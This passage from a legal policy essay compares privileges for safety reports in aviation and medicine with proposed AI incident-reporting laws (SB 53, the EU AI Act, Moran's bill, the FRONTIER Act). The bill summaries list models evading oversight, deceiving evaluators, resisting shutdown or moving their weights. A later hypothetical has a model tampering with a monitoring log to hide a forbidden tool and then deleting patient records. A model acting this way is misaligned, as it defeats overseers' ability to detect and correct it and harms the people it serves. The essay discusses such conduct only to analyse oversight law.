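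The fall after 1997 is better evidence about confidentiality, because Christensen mentions no change in the duty to report at that time. But it rests on two years' figures from one small country, and it concerns public access, so it does not show how Danish pilots would have reacted if only an injured passenger's lawyer could read their reports.

### Dutch controllers after a prosecution

On 10 December 1998, a trainee controller at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines Boeing 767 for take-off in poor visibility while a truck was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta pilots saw the 747 and stopped in time. Two investigations found mostly organisational faults, including confusing buttons on a new control panel and a supervisor who was also coaching the trainee.

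A prosecutor charged the trainee, the supervisor and an assistant controller with endangering people or property. In August 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and fined the other two about $450 each. An appeal court found all three guilty in September 2002 but imposed no penalty. During the proceedings, controllers' incident reports fell by half, according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022).

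The punishment was trivial, which suggests that controllers feared the prosecution itself. But the evidence for the fall is thin. FlightGlobal dates it from the prosecution in 2000, while the Dutch air traffic control company, LVNL (2024), says reports "tumbled" after the convictions in 2002. Neither gives the underlying counts. LVNL also had an interest in the result, because it used the figures to argue for changes in the law. LVNL describes the episode as still one of the only reported cases of its kind. At the time, a Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that no similar fall had appeared across Europe. Most European controllers had seen no colleague prosecuted, so this does not contradict the Dutch figure, but it means the claim depends on one company's experience.

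The Netherlands introduced protected reporting in January 2007. The transport inspectorate received 3,830 reports in the first half of that year, five times as many as in the preceding period. Inspectie Verkeer en Waterstaat's *Rapportage effecten over het eerste halfjaar na de gewijzigde Wet Luchtvaart* gives two reasons for the increase. The industry had previously thought that reporters lacked protection, and the law had not required companies to report on this scale.

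A follow-up a year later makes the second reason look more important. Zethof (2008), in *Implementatie van de EU richtlijn (2003/42/EG)*, records that when the inspectorate asked airlines, controllers and the associations of pilots and aircraft technicians about their internal reporting systems, none had seen reporting fall since the law changed and one had seen a clear rise. Most reports to the inspectorate came through those internal systems, so if protection had made staff five times as willing to report, the companies should have noticed. It is more likely that many of the extra reports already existed and the companies had not been sending them to the government.

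Sending reports to a regulator is still useful, because the regulator can spot a problem that affects several airlines. But that is different from persuading a frightened controller to file a report. The companies gave impressions rather than published counts, and the inspectorate was mainly checking whether fear of prosecution had reduced reporting.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2020) credits Regulation 376/2014 with increasing the number of reports across the EU. As with the Danish and Dutch figures, the increase is hard to attribute to protection alone, because the regulation combines protection with a duty to report.

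### Why counts rise and fall without a change in the law

NASA's reporting system, ASRS, received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023. According to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter, it now generally receives more than 10,000. The FAA has offered reporters some form of immunity throughout, so a new legal promise cannot explain the twentyfold increase. Trust may have grown as NASA kept its word. Reporting also became much easier. More than 99% of reports now arrive electronically, according to NASA, and some come directly from airlines' ASAP systems.

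The clearest sudden change in reporting to ASRS came when the pandemic cut air traffic, and was unrelated to the law. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, and had nearly recovered by 2023. Report counts therefore mean little unless they are compared with the number of flights.

Recent falls in ASAP reports are just as hard to interpret. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers 292 participants in a charter-industry programme, whose reports fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the earlier figures, that operators may have become safer, or that fewer people may have been reporting. The US Air Force's version of ASAP for its airlift and tanker fleet received 688 reports in fiscal 2024 and was expected to receive about 543 in fiscal 2025, according to The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation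 Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?* (2026).

To measure the effect of protection properly, researchers would need to know how many incidents go unreported. Paul Wilson, another Eurocontrol official, guessed that controllers probably left more than ten incidents unreported for each one they reported, according to FlightGlobal. Wei and Heim, however, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States are reported. The contrast fits the theory that fear discourages reporting, since pilots who hit an animal have usually done nothing wrong. But the rate may also be higher because these collisions leave damage and carcasses that other people can report.

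### When airlines' programmes lapsed

Four US airlines lost their pilots' ASAP programmes in disputes with unions. Delta's ended in 2006, and those at American, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. FAA rules required all parties to agree to a renewal. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) explains that the airlines and unions disagreed about whether, and when, an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake in a report.

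These episodes do not show how many hazards went unreported, because the closed programmes could not receive reports and pilots could still write to NASA. AeroSafety World gives no counts from before or after the lapses. The unions gave up the FAA's protection rather than accept the airlines' terms on discipline, which shows how much the employer's role mattered to them. In January 2009 Delta, which had by then merged with Northwest, agreed to restore a revised programme that resembled Northwest's existing one.

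Comair's pilots' programme lapsed only months after the airline had to hand over ASAP reports in the Lexington litigation. The timing could suggest that civil discovery drives pilots away, but AeroSafety World attributes all four lapses, including Comair's, to disputes about employers' treatment of reporters.

Other employees stayed in ASAP after the Comair ruling. At the end of 2008 the FAA counted nearly 170 programmes at more than 70 operators, and in January 2009 American started a new one for more than 18,000 flight attendants. This is some evidence that employees will join a reporting programme that lacks a civil privilege, but it does not show that they report candidly.

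The Flight Safety Foundation and others estimated that about 98% of the information from voluntary programmes would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World does not explain how they arrived at this figure. In the Netherlands, where prosecutors did charge air traffic controllers, reporting is said to have fallen by about half.

Factors besides legal protection also affected who took part. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that concern about sanctions deterred some airlines from joining the FAA's voluntary programmes, but so did the cost of equipment, especially for smaller carriers. AIN's *Comair Mechanics Pull Out of FAA Safety Program* (2010) reports that Comair's mechanics withdrew from their own ASAP that year because they no longer trusted anyone to run it according to the rules.

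Protection can also be too generous. The Transportation Department's inspector general audited ASAP in 2009 after a complaint from within the FAA. According to AIN's *DOT IG* (2009), the auditors found that poor guidance had allowed "inconsistent use and potential abuse" and told the FAA to make clear that the programme was not an amnesty.

### What the medical evidence adds

American states protect medical peer review to different degrees. Hospitals must report to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, when they seriously restrict a doctor's right to practise at the hospital. Susan Scheutzow's *State Medical Peer Review: High Cost But No Benefit* (1999) found no sign that hospitals in states with strong protection reported more of these restrictions. They should report more if strong protection makes doctors more willing to judge their colleagues.

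This study is the most direct test of a privilege against civil plaintiffs, and its result is discouraging for supporters. But the result is a correlation, and the study measured hospitals' reports to the database, which are very different from a nurse's report of a near miss. Hospitals might use a frank review to retrain a doctor, which would improve safety without producing a report. They can also avoid reporting a suspension by keeping it short. Most states had some protection by then, so the study mainly compared stronger laws with weaker ones and could not show what would happen in a state with none.

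The federal Patient Safety Act has not had a comparable test. HHS's inspector general surveyed hospitals nationwide for a 2019 report and found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO). Of those, 97% found the relationship valuable, and 80% said the PSO's feedback had helped prevent future harm. Hospitals that did not work with a PSO commonly thought it would duplicate work they were already doing.

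These figures show that many hospitals like PSOs, but they don't measure whether patients are safer. Hospitals that find their PSO useless are likely to leave, so satisfaction should be high among those that remain. Hospitals also had a reason to join besides the privilege. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, insurers selling plans on the new public exchanges could contract with larger hospitals only if those hospitals met patient safety requirements, and working with a PSO was one way to meet them.

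Surveys of clinicians put legal fear lower on the list than the debate about privilege might suggest. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six South Australian hospitals for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). They asked what stopped people from reporting:

| Rank | Doctors | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No feedback (58%) | No feedback (62%) |
| 2 | The form takes too long (54%) | No point in reporting near misses (49%) |
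| 3 | The incident seemed trivial (51%) | Forgetting when the ward is busy (48%) |

None of these six answers concerns the law. Australia is less litigious than the United States, so American doctors might answer differently. The result is also compatible with the survey that Wei and Heim cite, in which most physicians said that protection from discovery would make them more likely to report. A physician asked only about legal protection could sincerely welcome it and still not report, because the form takes 20 minutes and gets no reply.

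In aviation, too, people have reasons for not reporting that a legal privilege does not address. The Leiden psychologist Patrick Hudson advised the Dutch on their law and favoured broad immunity, but in *Drawing the Line* he also lists embarrassment, reluctance to report a colleague or a boss, and the belief that nothing will change among these reasons.

### From a report to a repair

Reports improve safety only if somebody acts on them, and this is easiest to show for individual hazards. In 2023 NASA sent Los Angeles airport a notice, based on reports to ASRS, about confusing taxiway markings, signs and charts. An airport official replied that the area met the required standards but that pilots might struggle to see the markings in bad weather. The official said the airport would repaint the large "X" on a closed piece of pavement, making it bigger and moving it closer to the runway edge,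 so that pilots did not mistake the area for one in use.

An inspector checking compliance would have passed those markings, and the problem came to light because a pilot reported being confused by them. It is clear enough that the report led to the planned repair, but not whether legal protection played a role in the pilot's decision to report. NASA does not say whether the pilot had taxied into the wrong place, and so had more to fear from reporting, or had merely noticed a faded "X", in which case the pilot had nothing to confess and might have complained to the airport directly.

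Few reports lead to a warning of this kind. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. Some alerts cover problems that people already know about. When NASA warned about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport in 2023, the airport already knew about the problem and was working with its controllers. Researchers can search the remaining reports for patterns, but nobody has counted how many accidents those reports prevented.

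Denmark offers a rare series of figures from before and after a safety campaign. Early reports under the new law described many cases in which aircraft might have entered a runway without permission. The authority launched a campaign in autumn 2002, and its analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives the yearly number of such runway incursions in Danish private aviation:

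| Year | Runway incursions |
|---|---|
| 2002 | 23 |
| 2003 | 52 |
| 2004 | 31 |
| 2005 | 18 |
| 2006 | 9 |

The fall after 2003 is encouraging and consistent with reports having led to a real improvement, but it does not prove that they did. Total reports to the authority stayed fairly steady over the whole period, so pilots had probably not stopped reporting altogether. However, the campaign may have produced the 2003 peak by teaching people to recognise and report incursions, which would make the later fall look steeper. With one troublesome airport and such small numbers, chance or a drop in training flights could also explain part of the fall.

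Voluntary reports may also give a misleading picture of what causes accidents. Hudson describes a 1990 study of a petrochemical company in which near-miss reports emphasised equipment and design, while the causes of actual accidents included more organisational problems, such as conflicting goals. Workers probably reported what they thought management could fix. Legal protection would not correct that bias, but workers might report more organisational problems if they saw management act on them.

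The large improvement in airline safety since ASRS began is weak evidence that protected reporting works, because over the same decades engines became more reliable, simulators improved, and airlines installed equipment that warns crews about terrain and other aircraft. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a few good or bad years can change the rate substantially. FlightGlobal reported that a European audit found air traffic authorities complying much more closely with Eurocontrol's safety requirements over four years, while incident reporting failed to improve. Compliance is not the same as safety, but the audit shows that other safety measures can improve without better reporting.

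### What lawsuits find

A privilege has a drawback if lawsuits also reveal hazards. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013), the legal scholar Joanna Schwartz surveyed more than 400 people responsible for hospital risk management, claims and quality improvement, and interviewed dozens more. The great majority said their hospitals used information from malpractice suits in their safety work.

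Lawsuits helped because patients sometimes complained about errors that staff had never reported. A suit also forced the hospital to collect records, question witnesses and pay experts to examine what went wrong, often in more depth than an internal review. By comparing many claims, hospitals could find departments or procedures that kept causing harm. Schwartz's respondents used lawsuits to fill gaps in incident reports, not to replace them.

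Her findings are descriptive, and she did not measure whether hospitals that studied their claims harmed fewer patients. She also recruited respondents through a professional society for risk managers, whose members may take more interest in lawsuits than other hospital staff do. But her work undermines the assumption that litigation only suppresses safety information. A hospital can lose some reports because staff fear being sued and still learn about other errors from lawsuits.

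The General Motors ignition switch case is a clearer example of a lawsuit leading to the discovery of a defect that a regulator had missed. Brooke Melton died in Georgia in 2010 after her Chevrolet Cobalt lost power and crashed. The federal road safety agency had considered investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and similar cars in 2007 and again in 2010, but decided against it both times. Melton's parents sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer compared the switch in her car with a newer one. He found that GM had changed the design without changing the part number. The old switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

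Litigation can also keep hazards hidden, because plaintiffs' lawyers work for their clients, and warning others is not always in a client's interest. In 1996 a group of injury lawyers and a safety consultant noticed a pattern of failures in Firestone tyres on Ford's sport utility vehicles. The *New York Times* reported in 2001 that they did not tell the regulator for years because they feared an investigation might find no defect and damage their clients' cases. GM's first settlement with the Meltons was confidential.

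A privilege for internal safety reports would not have stopped the engineer in the Melton case from finding the changed part by examining two switches. But the family also used discovery to obtain company documents showing that GM's engineers had known for years that the switch could turn off. The privilege might have kept some of those documents from the family, depending on why GM wrote each one. Without them, the family could still have proved that the switch was defective, but would have had a harder time proving that GM knew.

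## What protects AI developers' safety reports now, and what Congress has been offered

Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report serious safety incidents to the state. Journalists cannot get those reports through public-records requests, but the law does not stop a plaintiff or prosecutor from demanding them. One of several AI bills before Congress would add a privilege against lawsuits. It would protect reports that developers must file anyway, whereas Congress created the patient safety privilege to encourage voluntary reports.

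### California and other states

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

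Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Many near misses therefore fall outside the duty to report.

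SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act. The exemption also covers the summaries that large developers must file about catastrophic risks from using their models internally, and employee reports made through the law's whistleblower channel. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually, in anonymised and aggregated form, on the incidents it has reviewed.

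This is only a disclosure exemption. SB 53 does not bar discovery, so an injured person can ask the developer for its own copy of a report, just as the plaintiffs in the Lexington crash asked Comair. The law also does not restrict how reports are used. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The Attorney General can also seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of the law, which does not bar using a developer's own report as evidence.

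Other states have followed California. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before two members of Congress released a federal draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

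A state can keep reports out of its own public records, but it can offer a developer little protection in lawsuits elsewhere. Federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, so a state privilege would not necessarily protect a developer's incident reports if its shareholders sued it for securities fraud in federal court. Congress avoided this problem in the Patient Safety Act by creating a privilege that applies in both state and federal courts.

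### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk". Their developers must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Article 78 requires the authorities to respect the confidentiality of what they receive, including trade secrets.

The AI Act does not stop the Commission from using a developer's report against it. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU Regulation 376/2014 protects pilots much more strongly. Authorities may not use an incident report to attribute blame, and the people named in it have some protection from discipline. The AI Act has no equivalent of either rule.

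European plaintiffs may also soon find it easier to get documents. The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must take steps to protect trade secrets, but the directive has no exception for safety reports.

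### Private sharing between developers

AI developers can also warn one another directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The SAFE exchange, which was still a draft in August 2026, would be another private channel.

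Such channels could prevent a repeat of 1974, when United had no accepted way to warn TWA about the approach to Dulles. But no statute protects either one, and a contract binds only the companies that sign it. A member that promises not to publish a rival's warning still has to answer a subpoena for it. Sharing a document may even leave the sender worse off, because it can waive the sender's attorney-client privilege, and a plaintiff can then ask the recipients for the document as well.

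### Two cybersecurity statutes

Congress has already dealt with similar problems in cybersecurity, and the drafters of AI bills have borrowed from the results.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details such as the method an intruder used to defeat a security control. Sharing them is voluntary. A company that gives an indicator to the federal government keeps any privilege or trade secret protection it already had. The indicator is exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no federal, state or local government may use it to regulate the company's lawful activities or take enforcement action over them. The act also protects companies from lawsuits over the sharing itself and lets competitors exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. But it does not stop a plaintiff from using the shared information in a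 lawsuit about the underlying attack.

This law would easily cover a report that hackers had tried to steal a model's weights, but it often would not cover a report that a model had deceived its testers, because nobody had attacked a computer system.

The 2015 act is also temporary. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it that November only until the end of January 2026. In June, members of Congress were still seeking a longer extension, and a draft AI bill would have extended the act through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Information that companies share before the act expires stays protected afterwards, but a company that discovers a threat during a lapse has to decide whether to share it without that protection.

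The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is closer to the current AI proposals because it makes reporting compulsory. Companies in sectors such as energy and banking will have to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24.

In return, Congress gave these reports most of the protections in the 2015 act. It also barred anyone from demanding a report in discovery or using it in a trial, hearing or other proceeding before a federal, state or local authority. The bar covers drafts, emails and other records that a company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing the report, but the company's other records remain open to discovery. Companies that report voluntarily get the same protection.

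A company that fails to report can lose much of this protection. The agency can issue a subpoena and may pass what it learns to prosecutors or regulators, who can use it against the company. This gives a company a reason to report before the agency asks.

Courts have had little chance to interpret the bar on evidence, because the duty to report begins only once the rule that the agency proposed in April 2024 is final and in effect. An AI law that copied the act's wording would therefore adopt a privilege that has hardly been tested in court.

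### What Moran's bill would make developers report

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) largely copies it. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the bill's sponsor. He introduced it on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers, using capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would then have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of these things had happened:

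- A model tried to evade human oversight, deceive its evaluators or operators, get around safeguards or resist shutdown.
- Somebody stole a model's weights, or made a credible attempt to, or the model itself seemed to be trying to move them without permission.
- A model showed capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks, or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
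- A model showed, unprompted, that it could materially speed up or automate AI research, and the developer believed that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

Developers would not have to report deceptive behaviour that appeared only in a test designed to provoke it, unless that behaviour indicated how the model would act in deployment. The Secretary could add other categories by regulation.

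The bill also covers some near misses. A developer would have to report an incident that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but did not happen for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. One such reason given in the bill is that the user lacked the ability or intent to cause harm. For example, a developer would have to report that its model gave a curious student usable instructions for making a nerve agent, even if the student did nothing with them. This provision would not require a report if a filter had blocked the instructions.

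This goes further than California's law, but it is hard to enforce because often only the developer will know about a near miss. The developer must also judge for itself whether harm was "reasonably likely". A company worried about lawsuits could decide that harm was unlikely, or file a short, cautious report written by its lawyers. The FAA saw the same risk of minimal compliance in airlines, and this risk is probably the best reason to protect a mandatory report.

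### Section 2(d), clause by clause

The protections are in section 2(d). The first gives the Secretary 180 days to set up procedures for protecting sensitive information from unauthorised disclosure.

Moran's bill then exempts information submitted to the Secretary from the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and forbids its release under any state or local public records law. The bill cites the paragraph of FOIA that allows such exemptions, as new statutes exempting records from FOIA have had to do since 2009.

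A journalist might still learn about a report through Congress. The Secretary would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of reports, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing. A journalist could not use FOIA to demand information from them, because it does not apply to Congress. But the bill's restrictions on sharing apply to the federal agencies that receive a report, and its definition of an agency excludes Congress, so it would do little to stop one of the ten from describing a report to the press.

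The non-waiver clause would let a developer submit information to the government without losing attorney-client privilege, work-product protection or trade secret protection. For example, a company could attach a lawyer's memo explaining how thieves got into its systems and still refuse to give the memo to a plaintiff. The clause covers only submissions to the government, so sending the same memo to another AI developer could still waive the privilege.

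#### The bar on evidence and discovery

Under the privilege in section 2(d)(4)(A), nobody could use a report as evidence, or obtain it through discovery, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. The developer's own copy would be protected too, because the bar applies to the report itself and not just to the government that receives it. Airlines lack this protection for their ASAP reports. The bar on using reports in criminal cases is also unusually broad, since even the Patient Safety Act lets a judge release a report that contains evidence of a crime.

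The bar also covers communications and material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a sole-purpose test for hospitals partly because the Patient Safety Act has no such wording, but Moran's bill does. So a developer that used an analysis both to write its report and to fix the problem would have to give it to a plaintiff, unless another privilege protected it.

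The words "against the covered model developer" also leave a large gap. Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to answer customers, the model empties a customer's account, and the customer sues the bank. Because the developer is not the defendant, on a literal reading the customer could subpoena the developer's report. The customer could not use the report in a later lawsuit against the developer, but would know which engineers to question and which records to request. The 2022 cyber act avoids this problem by barring the use of a report in any proceeding, whoever the defendant is.

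#### The bar on enforcement and its exceptions

Section 2(d)(4)(B) of Moran's bill is a use restriction that would bar federal, state and local governments from using submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. Both cyber statutes have similar bars, but they expressly allow the government to use what it learns when writing general rules about cybersecurity. Moran's bill has no such provision, so a developer could object if the government tightened a rule after reading its reports.

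The answer to that objection would depend on the first of three carve-outs, which lets the Secretary and other agencies use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Commerce could presumably warn other developers about a flaw. It might also be able to restrict a dangerous model if another law gave it that power. Like Annex 19's rule on remedial action, the carve-out does not distinguish a safety measure from a penalty, and a developer that had to withdraw its main product might see little difference between them. The bill's definition of an agency covers only federal agencies, so a state government could not rely on this carve-out.

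The second carve-out lets the government use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself. Each report must include the date, or approximate period, when the developer discovered the problem. If a developer discovered a problem on 1 March and reported it on 20 March, the report would help prove that it missed the seven-day deadline. The Secretary could fine it up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence. This carve-out is hard to avoid in a mandatory system, but it gives a company that has already missed the deadline a reason not to report.

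Under the third carve-out, the bill would not affect anyone's liability for the underlying incident if that liability "can be established" with information obtained independently of the report. A plaintiff could still demand the model's activity logs and question the engineers.

It is less clear when a prosecutor's evidence counts as independently obtained. The Secretary could share reports with law enforcement agencies, which would have to follow the same restrictions. Suppose an FBI agent reads a report and then gets a warrant for the emails it mentions. The emails existed before the report, but the agent learned about them from it. A court would have to decide whether the emails were independent evidence, and a cautious company lawyer would assume they might be.

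All of this applies to reports submitted "under this section", which covers only mandatory reports and their supplements. A small developer that volunteered a warning about a model outside the law's scope would apparently get no protection, unlike a company that voluntarily reports a cyberattack under the 2022 act.

### One deceptive model, six documents

Suppose a developer uses its newest model internally to write software. The model edits a monitoring log to hide that it has used a forbidden tool. An engineer notices and warns the team in a group chat. The security team analyses what happened and repairs the monitor. The company's policy staff then draft a report for the Commerce Department. They also draft one for California, because the episode shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

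A year later a hospital is using the same model. The model hides another action and deletes patients' records, and the hospital sues the developer. If Moran's bill were law, the hospital's lawyers could probably get most of the documents about the first incident:

| Document | Could the hospital get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring logs | Yes | The developer kept them for its ordinary work |
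| Engineer's chat message | Yes | The engineer wrote it to warn colleagues |
| Security team's analysis | Yes, unless another privilege covers it | The team also used it to repair the monitor |
| Drafts of the Commerce report | No | The staff created them solely for the report |
| Report to Commerce | No | The bill protects it directly |
| Report to California | Probably | SB 53 does not block discovery, and Moran's bill protects only the federal report |

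Courts applying the Patient Safety Act have often released the first account of an incident and protected the later analysis. Moran's bill, by contrast, would give a developer a reason to put its most candid analysis only in the report and keep it out of the security team's work, where it would be more useful to the engineers who have to fix the model. The developer could also ask its lawyers to run the investigation and claim attorney-client privilege for it.

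California could help with the last document in the table. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declared it would follow that law could then meet California's reporting requirements by complying with it, even if the federal law did not require a report to the state. If California designated Moran's bill, the developer could file only the protected federal report. Until then, a plaintiff might get much of the same account from the report filed with California.

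### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) is a U.S. House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July 2026 version would require a developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Its definition of an incident resembles California's, but it covers the theft of model weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

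Developers would get much less protection for these reports than under Moran's bill. The Under Secretary would have to store them securely and limit access to staff who needed them. But the July text does not exempt incident reports from FOIA, bar their discovery in lawsuits or stop the government from using them to enforce the law. A developer could ask the government to withhold a report under FOIA's existing exemption for confidential business information, but the request might not succeed.

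State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and could then sue developers that broke the bill's reporting and transparency rules for up to $1 million per violation per day. The July text does not override state public-records laws, so each state would have to handle requests for its copies under its own law, and a report that one state kept secret might be available from another.

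Obernolte's bill includes a FOIA exemption, but only for reports and supporting materials from the independent organisations that would assess the largest developers' safety measures. The exemption applies once the Under Secretary receives these documents, although developers would have to publish redacted copies of the reports. It cites FOIA as a whole instead of the specific paragraph that new exemptions have had to cite since 2009, so a journalist could argue that it is invalid. The bill also gives the assessors, but not the developers, immunity from most lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they have assessed.

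The July version would also have stopped states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. A developer would then have filed a federal report with no exemption from disclosure instead of a California report, which state law exempts. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, has since produced a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place. Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

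### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Hashim and colleagues regard three proposals as serious attempts to regulate frontier AI: Trahan's revised bill, MONITOR and SAFE AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, so a developer would be reporting its failures to officials who might be able to block its products.

| Proposal | Main purpose | Status in early December 2026 |
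|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | Mandatory incident reports, with a privilege | Introduced in June, not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, safety frameworks and independent assessment | H.R. 9925 introduced in July, since revised by Trahan, not law |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (H.R. 9914) | Sharing between companies without antitrust liability | Introduced on 23 July and referred to the House Judiciary Committee |
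| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and mandatory safety standards | Discussion draft, with one Republican among its three sponsors |

The FRONTIER Act's supporters had hoped to move faster. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a September markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that he also wanted to add rules on containing AI models. The sponsors of the newer SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

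The SAFE AI Act could make protecting reports more important, because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. An earlier report of similar behaviour would be valuable evidence in such a case, since it could show the developer knew about the problem. Without a privilege, developers would have more to fear from writing these reports.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a House bill, addresses a different fear, that competitors who exchange information about their products will be accused of collusion. An antitrust exemption would let one AI company warn another more freely, but it would not by itself stop an injured person from demanding the warning in discovery. The bill's official record lists FOIA and the 2015 cyber act among the laws it cites, so it may also borrow some of their protections. Bob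 Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced it, and Obernolte, Trahan and Moran are among the cosponsors. Their support suggests that they see sharing between companies and reporting to the government as separate problems.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of the five bills that has not become law by then will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

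### The five-party test

Suppose that the developer reports the model that edited its monitoring log, and that all five parties want the report.

| Who wants the report | California's SB 53 | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil plaintiff | Can seek it in discovery | Cannot get or use it in a case against the developer | Can seek it in discovery |
| Prosecutor | Nothing prevents its use | Cannot use it in a case against the developer | Nothing prevents its use |
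| Regulator | Can read and use it | Can use it to reduce risks or enforce the reporting duty, but not for other enforcement against the developer | Can read and use it, as can state attorneys general who opt in |
| Employer | Cannot punish certain employees for warning about serious dangers | Faces no new limit on discipline | Faces no new limit on discipline |
| Journalist | Cannot get it under the state's public-records law | Cannot get it under federal, state or local records laws | No specific exemption, though a general one may apply |

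Moran's bill would protect the company more than its employees. The engineer who noticed the altered log could be fired for reporting it, and the bill would give them no remedy, although SB 53 might if their work involved managing such risks. A colleague who had set up the monitor badly would be at greater risk, because the company could use the report to dismiss them. A prosecutor could also try to use it against the colleague personally, since the bill bars its use only in cases against the developer.

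## Whether a similar privilege would suit AI developers

A privilege as broad as the one American hospitals have would probably be a poor fit for AI developers. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, outsiders rarely see their near misses, and a lawsuit is one of the few ways to force a developer to explain a failure. A narrower privilege is easier to defend, such as one that protects individual employees, or near misses that a company reports promptly and fixes.

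### The case for a privilege

A developer can easily keep quiet about a near miss, because often only its own staff know about it. Yet near misses may be more informative than accidents. Hoefer argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) that a collection of near misses can show which safeguards keep almost failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once.

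In October 2026 three US agencies, including the standards agency NIST, asked developers to share near misses with them voluntarily, and to preserve logs, look for root causes and write after-action reports. A developer that follows this advice will have a document stating what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that such a document could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise engineers to write less down.

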